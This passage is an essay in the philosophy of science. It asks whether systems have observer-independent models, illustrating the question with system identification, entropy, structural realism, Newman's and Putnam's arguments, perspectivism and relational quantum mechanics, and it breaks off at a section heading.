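# Whether real-world systems have models independent of any observer, and how such models could be inferred from data

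## What would it mean for a system to have a model of its own?

A scientific model is a simplified description of part of the world that lets people work out how that part behaves. Meteorologists model the atmosphere with equations for pressure, temperature and wind, and economists model a market with supply, demand and price. Every model leaves something out, and whoever builds it decides what. This raises the question of whether a system such as a gas or a planetary orbit has one right description for modellers to find, or whether every model depends on its maker's purposes, instruments and language, so that a different modeller would have arrived at a different and equally good one. The answer affects what we can claim programs have found when they build models from data with little human choice of variables or equations, as some now do.

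### Systems, models and data

A *system* is any part of the world that someone marks off for study. In *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000) give the example of a forest, with lightning, rain and wind as inputs and smoke as an output. Someone has to choose these four quantities before any data exist, and could also have chosen heat radiation as an output. They write that the choice depends on the modeller's objectives.

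From here on, a *model* means a set of variables together with exact or probabilistic rules that determine how the variables behave and what would be observed. An *observable* is a quantity recorded in the data, such as smoke. In the forest, one bolt of lightning starts a major fire and another starts a fire that soon dies, and Zeigler and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the vegetation was dry. If nobody measured dryness, it is a *latent variable*, meaning a variable in the model that is missing from the data. The *observer* is whatever records the data, with its particular instruments, purposes and limits. It can be a device, such as a smoke sensor on a pole.

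A *probability distribution* gives every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians usually use "model" to mean a family of distributions with an adjustable number, the parameter, whose value picks out one member. *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (2026) calls this the standard paradigm. A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case, since each value of the bias gives one distribution over heads and tails.

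The *data-generating process* is whatever in the world produces the data, including the measuring instrument. A stronger claim is that the world draws the data from one true probability distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject this stronger claim, at least for data about people. Suppose that among millions of credit records only three people share an exact profile, which includes a very high income, and two of the three defaulted. It is hard to call two thirds the true probability of default for that profile, because one more record would change the figure to a half or three quarters. The figure can also depend on whether the population covers ten years or twenty, which the analyst decides. Höltgen and Williamson trained models on US census data to predict income, some on one year of records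 and some on four. With their well-tuned models, about 10% of the individual predictions changed by at least 10%, although overall accuracy hardly differed. They accept that a true distribution can be a useful idealisation for gambling devices. Their argument is also compatible with the existence of a data-generating process, since people default for reasons whether or not there is a true probability that they will.

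### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Whether a system exists without observers is a separate question from whether a description of it holds without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* entry makes a related distinction between two claims that together make up realism about a subject. The first is that certain things exist, and the second is that their existence and properties do not depend on anyone's beliefs, language or concepts. For example, the moon exists and is spherical whatever people think. The sentence "the moon is spherical" needs speakers of English, but they do not affect whether it is true.

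It is harder to say that a model exists independently of observers than to say that the moon does, because a model also involves a choice of variables, and the system's existence alone does not obviously determine that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) points out that a world independent of minds need not even be as science describes it.

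The claim that a system has its own model could mean three things. The *existence claim* is that some description of the system is correct regardless of what anyone knows or wants. The *uniqueness claim* is that all correct descriptions of the system can be translated into one another. The *privilege claim* is that one choice of variables or one level of detail is right because of the system itself, not because of any observer's interests.

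Someone can accept that a system has a model of its own but deny that it has only one. For example, a list of every molecule's position and velocity correctly describes a gas in a sealed box, and so does a statement of its temperature and pressure. Physicists can calculate the temperature and pressure from the list, but they can't recover the list from them, because enormously many arrangements of molecules share the same temperature and pressure. If both descriptions count as correct, then two correct descriptions of a system can't always be translated into each other. A defender of uniqueness could reply that only descriptions at the same level of detail should be compared. That seems fair, but then somebody or something has to set the level.

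One can also accept existence and deny privilege. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam held that truth under a description is objective, but that no single representation of the world is uniquely correct. Privilege does not require uniqueness either, since a physicist might count both descriptions of the gas as correct and still think that the molecules are what the gas is really like. A model can also be unique without being privileged, though showing this takes a little arithmetic.

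### A mass on a spring

A mass of 1 slides without friction on the end of a spring of stiffness 1, in suitable units. The spring pulls the mass back toward its rest point with a force equal to its distance *x* from that point, so the acceleration is −*x*. At some moment the mass is at position 3 and moving outward with velocity 4. Three descriptions of this system follow.

| Variables | Values now | Rules |
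|---|---|---|
| position *x*, velocity *v* | 3 and 4 | *x* changes at rate *v*; *v* changes at rate −*x* |
| amplitude *A*, phase *φ* | 5 and −0.927 | *A* stays constant; *φ* grows at rate 1 |
| energy *E*, phase *φ* | 12.5 and −0.927 | *E* stays constant; *φ* grows at rate 1 |

The amplitude is the farthest distance that the mass reaches, and the phase is an angle, in radians, that tracks how far through its cycle the mass has come. The dictionary between the descriptions is short: *x* = *A* cos *φ*, *v* = −*A* sin *φ*, and *E* = *A*²/2. With *x* = 3 and *v* = 4, *A*² is 9 + 16 = 25, which gives the 5 and the 12.5. One unit of time later, all three descriptions put the mass at about 4.99, just past its turning point, with velocity −0.36. They will go on agreeing for as long as the spring lasts. (The dictionary has one gap. A mass that sits still at the rest point has amplitude zero and no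 phase at all.)

A ruler reads position directly, but that fact about the observer's equipment does not make the position and velocity model *the* model of the spring. Simplicity looks more promising as a criterion, but it does not single out the familiar variables either. A quantity that never changes and another that grows steadily have a very simple pair of rules. The difference *d* = *x* − *v* and the sum *s* = *x* + *v*, which are now −1 and 7, also follow rules of exactly the same form as position and velocity, because *d* changes at rate *s* and *s* changes at rate −*d*. So a program that received only the equations could not tell which pair was position and velocity and which was a mixture of the two.

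A sharp tap with a hammer could distinguish the two descriptions, because at the instant of the tap the velocity changes but the position does not, whereas *d* and *s* both jump. This is probably the example's best case for privileging position and velocity, since it does not depend on what anyone wants to know. But it does depend on how the spring interacts with other things, so an isolated spring would not provide this reason for preferring them.

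Physicists and philosophers have the same argument about mechanics as a whole, which has Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. *Quantum mechanics in configuration space in context* (2026) defends the Newtonian one as the most "perspicuous", meaning that it represents the properties of the physical system most directly. *Hamiltonian mechanics is conservation of information entropy* (2020) reports an argument that the Hamiltonian formulation is preferable to the Lagrangian because its geometry assumes less, needing a measure of volume where the Lagrangian needs a measure of length. The Hamiltonian formulation also replaces velocity with momentum, which is mass times velocity, though for this spring both are 4. The formulations usually predict the same motions, so observing springs will not settle which one to prefer.

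### Why "well-defined" should mean unique up to translation

A system's well-defined model need not have only one correct description in words and symbols. If it did, no system would have such a model, because even changing from metres to feet produces a different description. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, which appeared in Latin in 1687, in English in 1729 and in French in 1749, though nobody thinks that these are three theories.

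The opposite policy is to count two models as the same whenever they are *equivalent*, meaning they make the same predictions for every observation of a stated kind. Some twentieth-century philosophers took this view, but it runs into difficulty in quantum mechanics. Physicists widely take Bohmian mechanics and the standard formulation to predict the same results, yet particles always have definite positions in the first and never do in the second. If making the same predictions were enough to make two models the same, a single model of an electron would both include a definite position and exclude one. Not everyone accepts that such cases are common. Weatherall describes an argument by the philosopher John Norton that theories which truly matched in every prediction would either be the same theory or differ in a way that makes one clearly preferable, for instance because the other posits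 unnecessary structure.

The intermediate standard is translation. In the 1970s the philosophers Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine each proposed that theories are equivalent when every statement of one can be systematically translated into a statement of the other without changing what is true. In Glymour's precise version, each theory is extended with definitions of the other's terms, and the two are equivalent if the extended theories prove exactly the same sentences. The two descriptions of the spring pass this test, except in the motionless case, because *E* and *φ* can be defined from *x* and *v*, and *x* and *v* from *E* and *φ*, so that both yield the same facts. They express the same thing "in different words", to use a phrase from *Dualities in Physics* (2025).

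A translation has to preserve which quantities are the observables. *Hamiltonian mechanics is conservation of information entropy* notes a known result, that any Hamiltonian system is, at least locally, mathematically equivalent to a free particle, one on which no force acts. As the table shows, the bobbing mass can be described by a constant energy and a steadily growing phase, which obey the same rules as the speed and position of a puck coasting over ice. If a translation could ignore which quantity the ruler reads, the mass and the puck would have the same model. This requirement brings back a little dependence on the observer, because someone or something fixed what the observables were.

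Glymour also concluded that when two theories make all the same predictions but cannot be translated into each other, at most one of them is true. The uniqueness claim could then be true of the world even if no amount of data could show which description is correct.

### Looking inside a black box

Systems theorists, who study machines, organisms and economies with the same mathematics, have faced this problem since at least 1956, when the engineer Lotfi Zadeh named it *identification*. He imagined a black box with unknown workings, a set of inputs to try on it, and a class of models known to contain a right one. The task is to find, by experiment, a model that responds to every input exactly as the box does. Two decades later, Gaines observed in *General System Identification* that this definition assumes a great deal, since the investigator must choose the class of models before seeing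 any data. He added that people generally identify a system for a purpose, often to control it, and he considered the purpose an essential part of the problem. In his view, any measure of simplicity or closeness of fit is arbitrary until a purpose constrains it.

Even a perfect match between a model's responses and a system's covers only external behaviour. In *The Hierarchy of System Specifications and the Problem of Structural Inference*, Zeigler (1976) asked whether even an infinite comparison of behaviour could establish that a model has the mechanism of the real system. Structure determines behaviour, but many structures can produce the same behaviour. Zeigler and colleagues recall that manufacturers used this fact to clone the IBM personal computer. They observed at length what it did, then created different internal designs that did the same, which got them around the patents. A customer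 who only typed and read the screen could not have told a clone from the original.

The answer is fairly good for machines with a finite number of internal states and no randomness, which Gaines (1977) considers in *System Identification, Approximation and Complexity*. Among all such machines that reproduce a given record exactly, the one with the fewest states is unique apart from the names of its states, which is a very simple kind of uniqueness up to translation. But larger machines also reproduce the record, and the real box could be one of them. The data determine the most economical machine, but that the box is economical is an assumption the data don't supply. Extra assumptions like this can sometimes make a model *identifiable*, meaning that only one candidate fits the full probability distribution of the data.

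Randomness makes it harder to single out one model as the system's own. Gaines modelled random sequences, like those from coin tosses, with deterministic machines. The average number of states needed came close to the length of the sequence, which means the machines had more or less stored the data. If the models can be probabilistic, there is generally no single best one, because a closer fit may require a more complex model. Gaines proposed keeping every model for which any closer-fitting model is more complex. He also insisted that the ranking by complexity "is not intrinsic to the class of models", so two people may use the same class but disagree about which models in it are simple. In one reanalysis he measured complexity by the number of links between states instead of the number of states, and the search ran ten times faster.

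### Entropy, with a coin

For random sources Gaines scored models by the probabilities they assign, and the expected loss of the best possible identifier turned out to be an entropy function. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, and the entropy of a distribution is the average surprise:

*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

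A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. A coin with two heads has zero entropy.

*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then tosses it. Heads comes up with probability 3/4, so the toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits. For someone who knows which coin it is, the toss has 1 bit of entropy if the coin is fair and 0 bits if it is two-headed. The two coins are equally likely, so the conditional entropy of the toss given the coin is 0.5 bits. The difference, 0.31 bits, is the *mutual information* between coin and toss, which is how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. Which coin was drawn is a latent variable with 1 bit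 of entropy, and seeing one toss reduces that to an average of 0.69 bits. Seeing twenty tosses would reduce it almost to zero.

The person who saw which coin was drawn and the person who did not assign different entropies to the same toss, 0.5 bits on average and 0.81 bits, and neither has made a mistake. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and the distribution depends on what has been recorded. A good enough film of the fair coin leaving the thumb might also reduce its entropy below 1 bit. Few players at a gaming table have that information, and Höltgen and Williamson, following the philosopher Michael Strevens, think the odds there look like physical facts because they stay stable under nearly all the further information a player can get.

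## Is there one right description of the world?

Two people with different information can give the same coin toss different probabilities without either being wrong, but hardly anyone would say the same about whether the coin contains atoms. *Scientific realism* is the view that questions like the one about atoms have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that successful theories get the answers at least roughly right, even about things too small to see. So a scientific realist accepts the existence claim and is somewhat optimistic about how close science has come to the correct description. Most realists also assume uniqueness, since they talk of *the* true theory, and many think particles and fields are better candidates for the right variables than temperature or price, but neither belief follows from the rest of realism.

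### The argument from success

Hilary Putnam gave the standard argument for realism in 1975, though he later became one of its best-known critics. He wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If nothing like electrons existed, it would be very odd for calculations about electrons to keep giving the right answers.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued instead that surviving theories work because scientists discard the ones that fail. In his *constructive empiricism*, accepting a theory means believing that it is right about everything observable and staying agnostic about the rest. The physicist Caticha (2014), in *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, finds van Fraassen's explanation more persuasive than Putnam's, because scientists would not switch to a new theory unless it kept the old one's successes and added some of its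 own. But selection better explains why theories fit known results than why they correctly predict things nobody had yet looked for, so some realists rest their case on novel predictions alone.

James Ladyman, who takes a side in the dispute, surveys the objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007). One objection concerns base rates. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 theories are approximately true and always succeed, and that one in twenty of the other 990 succeeds by luck. Then about 60 theories succeed, but only 10 of them are approximately true. Success is therefore good evidence of truth only if true theories are not too rare, and nobody knows how rare they are. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender conclude that philosophers should stop defending realism about science as a whole and argue about particular theories instead.

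The historical objection has had more influence. In 1981 Larry Laudan pointed to successful theories that scientists later abandoned, along with the things those theories described. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, that filled all of space. According to current physics, neither substance exists, yet both theories made successful novel predictions. In 1819, for instance, François Arago found a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, where Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied there should be one.

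Some realists answer that "ether" always referred to whatever causes optical phenomena, which turned out to be the electromagnetic field. Laudan replied that this makes reference too easy, since any word introduced to explain a phenomenon would then refer to whatever causes that phenomenon. Other realists, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, commit themselves only to the parts of a theory that were responsible for its successful predictions. This restriction is reasonable, but it requires a way to identify those parts in advance. Critics such as Kyle Stanford complain that realists pick them out afterwards, by looking at what the next theory kept.

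### What survived from Fresnel to Maxwell

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that the surviving part is structure. His example was the change from Fresnel's ether to James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field. Light strikes a pane of glass at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside at a smaller angle *r*. For light polarised in one direction, Fresnel's theory gives the height of the reflected wave, relative to the incoming one, as

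sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

Light arriving at 45° bends to about 28° in ordinary glass, so the ratio of the reflected wave's height to the incoming wave's is about 0.30. Brightness is proportional to the square of the height, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light. Physicists after Maxwell derived Fresnel's formula from Maxwell's equations, in which the height of the wave is the strength of a field, although Fresnel had taken it to be a measure of the motion of particles in the ether.

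*Structural realism* is the view that we should believe what a theory says about structure. It comes in two forms. Worrall's followers mostly hold that structure is all we can know about unobservable things. Ladyman argued in 1998 that structure is what fundamentally exists, a position called *ontic* structural realism. Both forms accept the existence claim for structure. They also fit the uniqueness claim well, since two theories with different objects and the same structure would both be right. But they give up the idea that one inventory of objects is privileged. Some structure survives even from the theory of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. The theory treated burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as one kind of process, with smelting as its reverse, and modern chemistry still does.

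Stemeroff (2022) repeats Psillos's worry that scientists may keep old structure simply because it is convenient. Physicists could derive Fresnel's formula from Maxwell's equations without adding it as a separate assumption, which counts against this. A harder problem for structural realism is that the formula relates angles to brightness, both of which anyone can measure with a lamp and a light meter. Van Fraassen would also expect the formula to survive, because a theory that contradicted it would not have replaced Fresnel's. To be realists, structural realists have to commit to some structure beyond the pattern in the observations.

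### Newman's objection, with four objects

Bertrand Russell held in 1927 that we know the structure of the unperceived world and nothing else about it. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Newman (1928) argued that this leaves almost nothing to commit to. He began by defining structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that things related in one correspond to things related in the other, and vice versa.

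One of Newman's examples is a society of four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and the other two pairs have never met, so acquaintance forms a ring. A relation that forms a ring also holds among a teaspoon, a brick, the moon and Napoleon's hat, because in standard logic a relation is just a set of pairs, and the pairs teaspoon–brick, brick–moon, moon–hat and hat–teaspoon make up such a set. Such a relation holds among any four objects, without anyone having to do anything to them.

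Counting shows how much information this destroys. Four people make six pairs, and each pair is either acquainted or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. Only three are rings of all four people, so the statement "acquaintance forms a ring" rules out the other 61. The statement "some relation forms a ring" is true in all 64, so it rules out none. Newman pointed out that if Russell knew only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, he knew only how many things there are.

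Later structural realists express the structure of a theory with a *Ramsey sentence*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which replaces each term for something unobservable with "there is some property or relation such that". For example, a toy theory might claim that every sample that glows contains radium and nothing that contains radium stays cold. Its Ramsey sentence is "there is some property such that every glowing sample has it and nothing that has it stays cold". This is automatically true if no glowing sample stays cold, because glowing is itself such a property, and false if one does. So the Ramsey sentence amounts to the observable claim that glowing samples don't stay cold, with no claim about radium.

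William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that the result is general. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of objects. People sometimes overstate this by saying that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists that idea among common confusions, and Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, blames it on neglect of observation. Zahar's complaint is fair against the overstatement. But even when all the observable consequences are included, the realist can add only a claim about the number of objects, which leaves a position hardly different from van Fraassen's.

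### Natural relations and modal ones

Newman anticipated the objection that the teaspoon and the brick aren't *really* related. He imagined four events called *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and an artificial relation that only joins *a* to each of the others. Someone might exclude this relation because it is just a list of pairs, but "has a name from a different alphabet" joins the same pairs and is a genuine relation, even if a silly one. To exclude that as well, they would have to say that some relations are important and others trivial. Since nothing is known about these relations except which things they join, importance would have to be one of the world's basic, unanalysable qualities, which Newman thought absurd.

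Half a century later, David Lewis more or less accepted what Newman had found absurd. In his 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals", he held that a few properties are perfectly *natural*. Things that share them really resemble one another, and physicists try to find them; mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. Theodore Sider's 2011 book *Writing the Book of the World* extended the idea to logical words such as "there is". On his view, every sentence of a description could be true and the description could still divide up the world in the wrong places. Given naturalness, "some natural relation forms a ring" is informative again. If only one natural relation holds among the four people, the claim rules out 61 of the 64 patterns, as before.

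Anyone who accepts this rescue must also accept the privilege claim, which is that the world itself marks out certain relations, whatever we take an interest in. Structural realism began as a cautious retreat from claims about objects, but on this route it can go beyond the observations only by adopting the most ambitious of the three claims. Demopoulos also objected that scientists make significant statements about relations that aren't natural, and that an ordinary theory has more content than its Ramsey sentence whether or not anyone believes in natural relations.

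Ladyman's own reply is that Newman's conception of a relation is too thin. In his view, theories succeed because they capture *modal* structure, meaning what would happen, what must happen and what can't. Suppose four pendulums hang in a ring, with a spring between each neighbouring pair. If someone pushes one pendulum, its two neighbours start to move before the one opposite does. The set of pairs that joins the teaspoon to the brick supports no such prediction, because pushing the teaspoon does nothing to the brick. Ladyman adds that modal structure often survives a change of theory. For example, Newton explained that the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon is gravitationally locked to the earth, and this explanation still holds in current physics, although general relativity has replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

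This looks like the better reply, because interventions can test it. But it requires necessity in nature, which Lewis rejected. He held that the world was "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact" and that laws merely summarised it. Newman also noted in closing that even if someone could separate the relations that count from the rest, they would still need evidence that relations of that kind don't produce every possible structure. Such evidence is easy to get for pendulums, by pushing them and seeing that no spring crosses the ring, but nobody can intervene on the universe as a whole.

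### A universe that is a structure

Hamlin (2025), in *The universal theory of structure*, goes further than Ladyman. Critics had long objected that if only structure exists, nothing distinguishes the physical world from a mathematical object, and Hamlin accepts this conclusion. He holds that mathematical structures exist whether or not anything has them, and that they consist of positions and relations. The number 3, for example, is the third position in the structure of the counting numbers. He also hypothesizes that mathematics can describe the physical universe exactly and completely, and then proposes that the universe is one of these structures. He presents this last step as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, because the universe could match a structure perfectly and still have something more to it.

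Hamlin accepts the existence claim in nearly its strongest form. He also accepts uniqueness, because he treats different mathematical descriptions of one structure as redundant versions of each other. On his view, positions in the fundamental structure have a special status, while electrons and genes are probably derivative "real patterns", in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense. This view seems to weaken Newman's objection, though Hamlin doesn't present it as an answer to Newman. The objection assumes a stock of objects that could carry any structure, but a position in a structure has no identity apart from its relations, so it couldn't carry a different one.

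If every coherent structure exists, then learning that a structure with certain equations exists tells us nothing about our surroundings. We learn about them only from the fact that we live in this structure, which the physicist Max Tegmark, whose hypothesis Hamlin develops, calls our "cosmic address". Hamlin therefore treats being physical as relative to an observer, so a structure is physical for an observer inside it. He concedes that the theory makes no novel predictions at present, because nobody knows how to compare infinite classes of observers in different structures. It does conflict with theories in which quantum events are irreducibly random. Caticha rejects the idea of a world made only of relations, arguing that information has to be about something.

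### Putnam's argument about reference

Putnam turned against the kind of realism that his 1975 remark had supported. His *model-theoretic argument*, which he published in the late 1970s and in the 1980 paper "Models and Reality", concerns how words get attached to the world. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take an ideal theory. It is consistent, it agrees with every observation that anyone could make, and it has every other virtue, such as simplicity.
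2. Logicians have proved that every consistent theory has an *interpretation* that makes it true. An interpretation is a collection of objects, with an object assigned to each name and a set of objects, or of pairs of objects, to each predicate. (Logicians call it a "model", in a different sense of that word.)
3. Choose an interpretation with as many objects as the world contains, pair these off with the things in the world, and carry the assignments across. The theory's words now refer to real things, and every sentence is true of them.
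4. Since the theory already agrees with all observations, the assignments can leave words for observable things with their usual reference.
5. So the ideal theory is true under an interpretation that fits everything anyone could observe. Realists say that even an ideal theory might be false. They therefore have to explain what makes this interpretation the wrong one.

Newman's trick also works with words in place of relations. We can change what a theory's words refer to without making any of its true sentences false. For example, a theory might consist of two sentences, "the moon orbits the earth" and "the earth orbits the sun". We can reassign the names so that "moon" refers to the sun, "earth" to the moon and "sun" to the earth, and reassign "orbits" to a set of two pairs, the sun with the moon and the moon with the earth. Both sentences are still true, and so is every other sentence that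 was true before, because the changes cancel out.

One response is that "moon" refers to the moon because the moon causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, since someone can add the sentence about causes to the ideal theory and then reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. Lewis objected in his 1984 paper "Putnam's Paradox" that the causal account requires only that causation connect the word with the moon, not that people hold a theory that includes this claim. Lewis himself thought that naturalness helps determine what words refer to, so "orbits" refers to orbiting because orbiting is a far more natural relation than the scrambled one. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that Putnam's argument can't prove realism contradictory. It also means that Lewis answers Putnam with the privilege claim, just as he would answer Newman.

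Putnam concluded that the question "what objects does the world consist of?" makes sense only within a theory or description. He called his position *internal realism*. He still held that truth under a description is objective, but he explained it as what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions, so he accepted the existence claim only in a weakened form. He gave up that account of truth in the 1990s but still denied that any one description is privileged.

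### Three objects or seven

The rejection rests mostly on a different argument, which Putnam called *conceptual relativity* and illustrated in his 1987 book *The Many Faces of Realism*. Most people would say that a world with three individuals, *x*, *y* and *z*, contains three objects. Some Polish logicians held that for any objects there is also an object that is their sum, as a pair of shoes is the sum of two shoes. They would count seven objects: *x*, *y*, *z*, *x*+*y*, *x*+*z*, *y*+*z* and *x*+*y*+*z*. Putnam thought it a mistake to ask which count is correct. The two counts look incompatible, but nothing in the world settles which is right.

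A realist can reply that the two ways of counting can be translated into each other. The person who counts seven can express "there are three objects" as "there are three objects with no smaller parts". The person who counts three can express "there is an object that is partly red and partly black" as "there is a red object and there is a black object", if each individual is all one colour. In general, each sum corresponds to a choice of one or more of the three individuals, and there are 2³ − 1 = 7 such choices. With these translations, each speaker can state every fact the other can.

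The two counts fail Glymour's test of equivalence, because however each side defines the other's terms, one still proves that there are exactly three things and the other that there are exactly seven. To treat the counts as equivalent, the test has to let each side define new *objects* out of old ones as well as new terms. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson studied a looser standard of this kind, called Morita equivalence, in 2016. Putnam's example does not refute the uniqueness claim under this standard, which seems the right one to use given how much the two speakers can tell each other.

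The translation does not settle whether sums exist. Each speaker can treat the other's language as a convenient way of talking about the facts as described in his own. Sider would say that one of them still uses "there is" in the sense that fits the world's own divisions, while Putnam would deny that there is such a sense. Neither observation nor any difference in what the speakers could infer or predict bears on this dispute. The example is therefore weak evidence against a single correct description up to translation, but rather better evidence against any description being privileged, at least about how many objects there are.

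### Goldfish, eyes and useful atoms

Several more recent positions try to keep science objective while giving the modeller a larger role. Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow set out *model-dependent realism* in their 2010 book *The Grand Design*. They hold that we can usefully ask only whether a model agrees with observation, not whether it is real, and that if two models agree with observation equally well, neither is more real than the other. They imagine a goldfish that watches the room through its curved bowl. An object that we see moving in a straight line would appear to the fish to follow a curve, but the fish could write down laws for these curved paths and use them to predict what it saw. Its laws would be more complicated than ours but equally valid.

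The fishbowl example fits the view that there is one right description better than Hawking and Mlodinow suggest. Anyone who knows the shape of the bowl can convert the fish's laws into ours and back, so both sets of laws express the same facts in different notation. Hawking and Mlodinow also compare science to an atlas, in which no single flat map covers the earth well and the maps agree where they overlap. But they agree because they all depict one globe. The comparison gives a reason not to privilege any one map, but does little to show that there are several realities. The case for several realities would be stronger if models disagreed where they overlapped and no translation could reconcile them.

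Margaret Morrison has argued that nuclear physics contains such a case. Physicists use both the liquid-drop model and the shell model of the nucleus. In the liquid-drop model, protons and neutrons are packed together and interact strongly, like molecules in a droplet, which helps to explain how nuclei split. In the shell model, they move almost independently in separate orbits, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 50 or 82, are unusually stable.

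*Perspectival realists* take cases like this seriously but still think scientific claims can be true. Ronald Giere's 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism* starts from colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye and some have two, so the same scene looks different to each group, though neither sees it wrongly. Giere thought that instruments and theories are also limited to certain aspects of the world, so scientists can justifiably claim only how things are from a given perspective. Michela Massimi's 2022 book *Perspectival Realism* treats rival models more as guides to what is possible than as pictures of the world, and argues that scientists with different perspectives can combine them to learn about the same phenomena. Giere and Massimi both hold that the world constrains every perspective and that every description is made from one.

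An ordinary realist has a good answer to the colour example. It's a fact for everyone, whatever their eyes, that a certain surface produces one response in a two-cone eye and another in a three-cone eye. Anjan Chakravartty has argued similarly that perspectives reveal a thing's various dispositions, which themselves belong to no perspective. The realist can also say that the two models of the nucleus are both approximations to the quantum mechanics of protons and neutrons, good in different respects. But this second answer gives the more detailed description authority over the two models, and a perspectivist can ask why more detail should give it that authority.

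Caticha's *informational pragmatic realism* is the most explicit about what modellers contribute. For him, models are schemes for drawing inferences from incomplete information, and "true" is a compliment we give to ideas we can trust. People invented the concept of a chair for their own purposes, but once they have it, someone who says there is a chair in front of him can be objectively wrong. In his view, atoms are as real as chairs, and saying anything more about how the word "atom" corresponds to the world is meaningless.

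He combines this with a mathematical rule for changing one's mind. Start with a distribution *q*. When new information arrives, consider every distribution *p* that satisfies it, and choose the one with the highest relative entropy:

*S* = −Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

This keeps *p* as close to *q* as the information permits. Suppose that a box repeatedly displays 0, 1 or 2. One observer starts by giving the three numbers equal probability. Another knows that the number is how many of two coins inside the box show heads, and starts with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both then learn that the average is 1.5. Under Caticha's rule, the first observer should give the number 2 a probability of about 62%, and the second should give it about 56%. The rule is the same for everybody and doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, but the starting distribution still reflects which variables each observer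 had in mind.

Caticha's main argument against stronger forms of realism is that explaining a theory's success by its truth is empty, like saying opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. This is a fair criticism of simply calling a theory true, but it works less well against a particular explanation. Saying that pollen grains jiggle in water because molecules keep hitting them is not empty, and it seems to require that molecules exist, not just that it is useful to talk about them.

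### Relative to a frame, not to a mind

In physics, a quantity can depend on a point of view without depending on anyone's thoughts. Suppose that a rocket travels 3 light-years at 60% of the speed of light. The trip takes 5 years by clocks on earth and 4 by the rocket's own clock, even if nobody is aboard. Neither duration is more correct, and special relativity gives the rule for translating between them. In years and light-years, the square of the time minus the square of the distance is 25 − 9 = 16 from the earth and 16 − 0 = 16 from the rocket, where departure and arrival happen in the same place. Carlo Rovelli's *relational quantum mechanics*, first proposed in the 1990s, extends this idea to the states of physical systems. Suppose that a device in a sealed laboratory measures a particle's spin and registers "up". Relative to that device, the spin is up. Relative to a second device outside,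 which has interacted with neither the particle nor the first device, the particle has no definite spin yet and the first device has no definite reading; the two are only correlated. Rovelli holds that both accounts are correct and that any physical object can be the observer. Relativity has no privileged frame, but its descriptions can be translated into one another and so amount to a single description. In Rovelli's original version, it was hard to say how the two accounts could be translated into each other. To address this, Emily Adlam and Rovelli added a postulate in 2023 that if the second device later measures the first one's record in the right way, it will find "up".

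## Does a set of data single out the real patterns in it?

Observers whose records agree must still infer a claim about the world from those records. For example, no single thermometer reading shows by itself that lead melts at about 327 °C. If a chemist measures the melting point of one sample four times and reads 327.1, 327.9, 327.4 and 327.6 °C, the chemist will report the average, 327.5 °C, which matches none of the readings.

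Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, used the melting of lead to distinguish *data* from *phenomena*. Individual temperature readings are data, and lead's melting point is a phenomenon. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but no theory explains why one reading came out at 327.4. That reading depended on the purity of the sample, the gap between the sensor and the metal, when the chemist noticed the melting, and many other factors. Bogen and Woodward concluded that theories explain phenomena, and that data serve as evidence for the phenomena.

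To infer the melting point from the readings, the chemist has to assume something about the errors. The average is a good estimate if many small causes disturb the readings independently, are about equal in size, push up as often as down and add together. Woodward (1989) pointed out that claims about phenomena can go wrong in more complicated ways than claims about data, because investigators may overlook a background factor or mistake a quirk of the instrument for a real effect. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high would give an equally tight cluster around 329.5, and that cluster would be a genuine feature of the data. So something has to distinguish the patterns that reveal phenomena from the others.

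### Bar codes and gliders

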